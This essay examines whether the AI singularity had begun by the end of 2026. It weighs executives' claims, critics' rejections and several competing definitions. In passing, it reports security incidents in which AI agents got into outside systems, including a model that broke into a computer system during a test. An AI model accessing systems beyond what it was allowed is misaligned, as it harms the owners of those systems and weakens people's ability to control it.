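Of the possible explanations, progress in AI has the most support. Forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when new models disappointed them, and earlier again in 2026, when results improved. Faith or salesmanship alone would not have produced the move to later dates. Kaplan's change of mind in 2023 also fits, since he had resisted other fashionable technologies. Reddit's singularity forum grew fastest just after ChatGPT appeared. By late 2026, believers could cite several announcements from a single week. Bauschard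 (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic and OpenAI made rival announcements, five hours apart, that they had proved a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. He urges caution about several of these claims.

The host of the C-Realm Podcast wrote in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* that he had believed in the singularity until about 2007, when he became convinced that falling oil production would soon bring down industrial civilization. He thought this would prevent AI from ever arriving, so he stopped using the word "singularity", partly to protect his reputation among people who expected collapse. Instead, fracking produced a glut of oil, and AI arrived. In 2026 he started using the word again, but he no longer believed the singularity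 would bring paradise.

He seems to have been responding to evidence, but he also moved from one dramatic story about the end of ordinary life to another and back, as the apocalyptic explanation predicts. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether people who had never been drawn to such stories also changed their minds. Kaplan and many of the AI researchers in Grace's surveys probably did.

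The approach of the predicted dates explains less. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, begins by noting that Vinge's thirty-year deadline had recently passed, and many articles mention Kurzweil's 2029. But Good's deadline passed in 2000 and von Foerster's in November 2026 without causing a comparable mood. Axios pointed out that leading thinkers had chosen dates anywhere between 2000 and 2045, so some famous date is always close during that period. Writers also misremember the dates. Jefferson Public Radio said Kurzweil predicted that AI would pass human intelligence in 2045, but his date for human-level AI was 2029. It is more likely that AI's progress revived interest in the old dates than the reverse.

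AI companies profited from the story. Streitfeld observed that in early 2023 Silicon Valley was recovering from layoffs, higher interest rates and the collapse of the cryptocurrency boom, and that Microsoft's value then rose by half a trillion dollars in a few months. Axios reported that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by August 2026. The cognitive scientist and industry critic Gary Marcus argued in a post, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job.

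This is a good reason to discount what such people say, but it doesn't explain why others agree with them. Yudkowsky and the Extropians believed in the singularity decades before anyone could sell it, and the forum writers had nothing to sell. Karnofsky is a mixed case, because he ran a charity's research but his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. The best evidence comes from people whose belief costs them money. *Is This the Singularity?* describes an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Altman's effort to calm rumours in January 2025 is also evidence against constant hype, but weak evidence, because a company also loses when customers expect too much.

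Claims that the singularity has already begun depend most on a looser definition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts the unmistakable break Kurzweil predicts with the gradual change Altman describes, in which each new ability can count as another sign of the singularity. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. Marcus complained that the chief executives had given no definition.

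Grace's team used the same definition of human-level AI in 2022 and 2023, yet the forecast moved 13 years closer, so a looser definition can't explain why the singularity came to seem near. Most of the change in expected dates therefore came from progress in AI. The looser definition does explain much of why people went from saying the singularity was near to saying it was happening now.

### A new religion?

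Critics have compared the singularity to a religion for decades. In Streitfeld's report, the software writer Baldur Bjarnason likened AI leaders to monks in the year 1000 discussing the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry believers up to heaven. Rodney Brooks said AI leaders wanted eternal life without having to believe in God.

The philosopher John Gray wrote about Kurzweil in similar terms in *The New York Review of Books* in 2011. His book *The Immortalization Commission*, published that year, connected the hope of defeating death through science with Victorian investigators of spiritualism and a group of Bolsheviks called the God-builders. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made a more detailed comparison in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI". He found that Moravec and Kurzweil, like the writers of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, promised an escape from a flawed world into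 a perfect one, with better bodies.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides such stories into six steps and matches each to beliefs about AI:

| Step | In beliefs about AI |
|---|---|
| A spoiled world | Imperfect bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from both |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
| A threat to survival | A superintelligence with the wrong goals |
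| Rescue | A few technologists make it safe |
| Utopia | Abundance, life on other planets, minds without bodies |

Hardly anyone believes the whole list, though the match is striking. Altman expects abundance and hopes to get there "uneventfully", which leaves out most of the tribulation. Many who expect extinction doubt that anyone will come to the rescue. Ruby Thelot gets the complete pattern by combining the hopes of one group with the fears of the other. The steps can also fit real dangers that have nothing to do with faith. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who deflect an asteroid at the last second.

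Thelot notes that people have publicly predicted the end of the world more than 200 times. That record is a fair reason to start out sceptical, although nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. The record is better for forecasts of only a great transformation, since farming and industry each brought one.

The political criticism is stronger because it doesn't require the forecast to be false. Thelot asks who would be saved. The best-known prophets of AI are mostly wealthy Western men, and only people who could pay would be able to upload their minds or leave the planet. Meanwhile, facial recognition misidentifies Black people and hiring software shuts out disabled applicants. Altman's essay does call for cheap and widely available superintelligence, but it puts this after solving the problem of controlling AI and doesn't explain who would enforce that access.

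The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a different political problem in "The First Church of Robotics", a 2010 article in *The New York Times*. He argued that talk of artificial intelligence lets people avoid accountability by pretending that machines can take over human responsibilities. An event that seems to happen by itself also lets people avoid accountability, because nobody appears to have decided on it. In 2023, Streitfeld reported, Altman and some colleagues wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

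### How believing in the race speeds it up

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine the effects of such beliefs. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them into a strong group, who think this is certain, and a weak group, who think it is likely. They contrast both groups with sceptics, who either expect slower progress or doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

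Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that the two sides differ over three questions that knowledge of current AI cannot settle:

- Can a machine be truly intelligent, and could people tell?
- How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
- Will new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles?

Fisher and Severini trace an influence from early believers to modern experts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys instead. But only 31% of the people he and Müller approached for their survey had replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the two had helped to run. Such people were probably already unusually interested in the singularity. This is a good criticism of that survey, though Grace's later surveys drew on the main AI conferences and gave broadly similar dates. The last of the three questions is less philosophical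 than Fisher and Severini suggest, because economists can at least partly measure how much progress a given amount of research produces.

Their most important point is that a company or government that believes AGI is coming will hurry to build it before its rivals, who will see this and hurry too. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge had argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that people would do anything to build them first.

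Even a weak belief in a coming singularity can drive investment in AI. Suppose a company sees a 5% chance of winning a market worth $10 trillion. The expected value is $500 billion, so the company could justify enormous spending on an outcome it considers unlikely. If its rivals make the same calculation, they all join a race that none of them expects to pay off. If the technology is possible, the extra money probably brings it closer. The same belief can also slow the race when people who fear the result demand limits on it.

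Fisher and Severini say that they don't aim to discredit the transformationalists, and their evidence would not do so. A forecast can be correct even if it resembles the Book of Revelation and raises a start-up's valuation. These origins do affect how much trust a speaker deserves. Altman's claim that the takeoff has begun deserves less trust than the same claim from someone with no shares to sell, but a solved mathematical problem is equally strong evidence whoever announces it.

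## Had the singularity begun by the end of 2026?

The singularity had not begun by the end of 2026 under the stricter definitions. No machine met Good's requirement of surpassing people at every intellectual activity, and the merger of people with their machines that Kurzweil expects had not happened. But AI was producing new mathematics faster than mathematicians could absorb it, which fits part of what Vinge described. Several technology leaders announced during 2026 that the singularity had begun, and most meant a gradual acceleration.

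### Who said so, and on what evidence

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). Marcus traced similar remarks by Musk back to 2017, so the January statement is weak evidence of a change in 2026.

In May, Demis Hassabis closed the keynote at Google's annual developer conference by placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that he and his colleagues had debated whether to end with that line. To Hassabis, "singularity" means "the era that we're in". He said that AI agents were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He thought AGI was possible within five years, with ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times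 the speed, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). His two descriptions don't quite match, since "foothills" suggests the singularity is still ahead, while "the era that we're in" suggests it has begun.

Altman was more definite, saying on the *Relentless* podcast in late July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ten years earlier Altman and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. Altman also predicted that AI would automate 30% to 40% of the tasks people do, according to Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן*. A forecast isn't evidence that the singularity has begun, and this one leaves most tasks to people. Musk wrote in July that AI was already superhuman in many fields, citing recent mathematical results and security incidents in which AI agents had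 got into outside systems.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, gave an exact starting date. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded on stage in the spring, Patrick Collison says they had opened the previous day by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April if counted from 1 January. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) called the word "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced itself from millenarian forecasts. The letter explained that the founders had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies, and had decided to take it seriously.

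Stripe gave Kahn three figures for 2026:

- The number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up Delaware corporations, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump in Stripe's history.
- The median new customer earned 50% more revenue than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out the Singularity Has Begun* called the rise in new firms the only meaningful evidence in the letter. The rise is real but looks much smaller outside Stripe. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to need employees. If Atlas doubled while one-person firms grew by 20%, much of its growth probably came from winning a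 larger share of new companies. Stripe conceded a similar point about its customers, who grow faster than the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

The letter also had business purposes. The Collisons were announcing their largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. They argued that a private company could better navigate a world that was "becoming harder to predict", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) inferred that any public share sale was on indefinite hold. They invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars a year, nearly ten times today's, but gave no date. A tenfold increase takes 78 years at 3% annual growth and about nine at the 30% that Tom Davidson called explosive.

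### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that it had. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) published the text of a lecture he gave on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He told the audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

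Clark started from the problem that Bloom and colleagues had measured, that countries need ever more researchers to keep making progress. He argued that AI can now supply some of that labour. This had happened first in software, and he said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expected science and robotics to follow, and gave examples from 2026:

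- In mathematics, AI had produced solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and to the Jacobian conjecture, often supplying the core insight.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI had largely designed were in trials.
- In laboratories, AI systems could increasingly run equipment remotely, which makes it easier to automate experiments on batteries and other materials.

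Clark found it most striking that all these results came from the same underlying technology, and most of them from the same general-purpose models. A model that improves in every field at once could change the pace of science as a whole, while a tool that speeds up one field has a limited effect. Clark acknowledged that he was both describing the change and helping to cause it. He also has a financial interest in it, though his examples are easier to check than Altman's impressions.

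Musk returned to the subject in November. On the 20th, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. The proof shows extraordinary mathematical ability, but Musk was claiming general superintelligence.

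### The rejections

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day. He asked how superintelligence could exist without "level-5" cars, which would drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while carmakers have billions of hours of recordings to train on. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected that the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

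The readers have a point about the 20 hours, but LeCun's comparison still shows that AI learns physical skills far less efficiently than people do. In May he had paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought intelligence was what you do when you don't know what to do. A system that needs billions of examples does badly by that standard. But his argument doesn't refute Clark's claim, because AI could transform science without being able to drive in a snowstorm.

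Marcus went through several definitions soon after Altman's podcast and found that AI met none of them. People could still switch the systems off, he argued, and companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. He also cited ten tasks from a bet he had made about 18 months earlier with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. An AI as good as the best people should be able to do all ten, but by his count existing AI could do no more than two. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

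Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the comparison between human and machine intelligence. In an article quoted by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they wrote that there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. They argued that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, but because it talks like a person, people imagine a mind catching up with theirs. They also argued that today's models don't learn or change while in use. A model that has broken into a computer system during a test is the same model afterwards, so they saw such incidents as security failures, not signs of an awakening.

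Their first argument is persuasive against anyone who says that AI has passed "the human level". But it doesn't rule out Good's machine, which would have to beat people at every activity, a standard that doesn't require a single scale. Their second argument is weaker, because a model that never changes can still help its developers build a better one, so each generation can improve on the last. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge expected faster progress to include "the creation of still more intelligent entities", and he didn't require a machine to rewrite itself.

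Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity as "all made up". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* reports his view that people who predict disaster spend too much time on science fiction because it "makes them sound smart". In an interview with Axios (2026), he said such ideas could lead Washington to overreact, slow the adoption of AI and weaken the United States.

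Huang objected to the effects of the talk, which have no bearing on whether it is true. He isn't sceptical about what AI can do, since according to Srugim he had said earlier in the year that AGI was already here. His interests are also a reason to give his view less weight, as Altman's are, because Nvidia sells more chips if companies adopt AI quickly and governments stay calm.

### Crossing a horizon without noticing

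Bostrom thought people might be unable to know when they had entered the singularity. He compared entering it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, when "everything still seems the same as before" to the traveller. This answers the common objection that life in 2026 felt too ordinary for a singularity.

But the comparison supports neither side. If people would notice nothing after crossing the horizon, they should expect an ordinary day whether or not they have crossed it. Someone falling into a black hole could at least calculate the horizon's position from the black hole's mass, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and thought AI still lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared working with it to having a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the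 job".

The event horizon metaphor also implies that nobody can turn back. People could test this by trying to stop. Marcus believed that they still could and that greed was the main reason they didn't. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, similarly said of that summer's security incidents that the agents had worked in ways nobody foresaw, but that people had set the tasks and the developers were able to shut the agents down. Neither argument shows that rival companies and governments would agree to stop, which is harder to achieve than switching off one system.

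### One definition at a time

| Definition | What it requires | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Unmet |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and people can no longer predict what follows | Partly met |
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold | Unmet |
| Clark | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Met in mathematics, unproven elsewhere |
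| Stripe | A large change in long-run business trends | Met by Stripe's own figures |
| Hassabis | "The era that we're in" | Met whatever happens |

**Good.** By December, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had published 722 mathematical papers generated by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems. Very few mathematicians could match any one of the best results. In May, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, had said that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models AGI, though he thought they still could not learn from experience.

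Good's machine would not have the gaps that AI still had in 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles whose unfamiliar rules the solver must work out, the best model scored 30.2% on 24 July, while people generally score close to 100%. More capable models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also considered AI weak at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Even Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who expected superintelligence within 12 to 18 months, said in October that models still struggled with some tasks people find fairly easy.

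**Vinge.** Greater-than-human intelligence now drives progress in parts of mathematics, but people still direct most research, including AI research. Prediction has also become harder. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress, and the Collisons noted that many predictions by wise people had already proved wrong.

Vinge meant that the old ways of thinking about the future would stop working altogether, so failed forecasts alone do not show that the singularity has begun. The COVID-19 pandemic ruined nearly everyone's plans for 2020, and nobody calls that a singularity. The Collisons called the world harder to predict, but in the same letter they forecast that more than ten of their products would each bring in over $100 million by the end of the year. Businesses evidently still find such forecasts worth making. Of the signs Vinge listed,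 computer hardware has kept improving and software has taken over some skilled work, but mass technological unemployment has not followed.

Kurzweil's billionfold expansion of intelligence is about 30 doublings. Even if productivity is generously counted as intelligence, the 1.7-fold gain implied by OpenAI's staff survey is less than one doubling, and the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported is fewer than four. Fitting all 30 doublings between 2026 and 2045 would require one every seven or eight months.

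Kurzweil's deadline is still 19 years away, so his forecast hasn't failed. He now describes the merger so loosely that it could seem to have started. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". Writing would also count as a merger by that standard. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted a physical connection between brains and computers, and few people have any such implant. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns against wanting one. She argues that enough changes to a brain may leave a different person, so the original person could die without anyone knowing.

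Clark's definition, which describes a pace that people struggle to follow, closely fits what happened in mathematics. OpenAI released its papers all at once, and some mathematicians expected to need months or years to understand them. Some grieved for the discoveries people would no longer make, and others questioned the point of continuing to work.

Clark's other examples show that AI can contribute to science but not that science as a whole is moving faster. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a drug designed by AI still has to go through trials in patients, whose bodies respond no faster to it than to any other drug. The amount of code Anthropic writes measures effort rather than discoveries. To show that the long decline in research productivity had reversed, Clark would need figures like those Bloom's team collected, such as crop yields or years of life saved per medical researcher.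 He gave none, and it may be too early for any to exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab still rated growth in total factor productivity as neutral in July.

### What would count as being wrong?

Von Foerster named a day, so by 14 November 2026 it was clear that he had been wrong. No comparable event could refute Hassabis's description of the present as the foothills of the singularity, because continued progress in AI would fit it and a stall could mean only that the foothills are longer than he thought. The Collisons also gave an exact date, 1 January, but they chose it afterwards to mark a change in their own figures. They haven't said whether a fall in company formation would end the singularity.

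Gradual change also makes opposing theories hard to tell apart. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects spread slowly through the economy, unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In a keynote that summer, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his 2025 essay, Altman also expected each new ability to become routine while daily life went on. He and Narayanan disagree about how large the final change will be, but events over the next few years could fit both views.

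A gradual process can still be testable. Historians can place the Industrial Revolution within a few decades, although it had no first day, because economic growth rose and stayed higher. Those who say the singularity has begun could likewise name a quantity, the level it should reach and a deadline. Hassabis has proposed a similar test for AGI. In his "Einstein test", described in La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, a model would know nothing discovered after 1901 and would have to arrive at special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. A model could clearly fail this test, though it would be hard to run fairly because its designers know the answer and could unintentionally give hints.

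Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute. Under a definition as strict as Good's, a critic can always look for another task that people do better. Marcus's ten tasks are fairer because he and Brundage wrote them down in advance. He counted the tasks AI had completed before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many scientists would rank that proof with a Nobel-winning discovery, so he may already have to raise his count.
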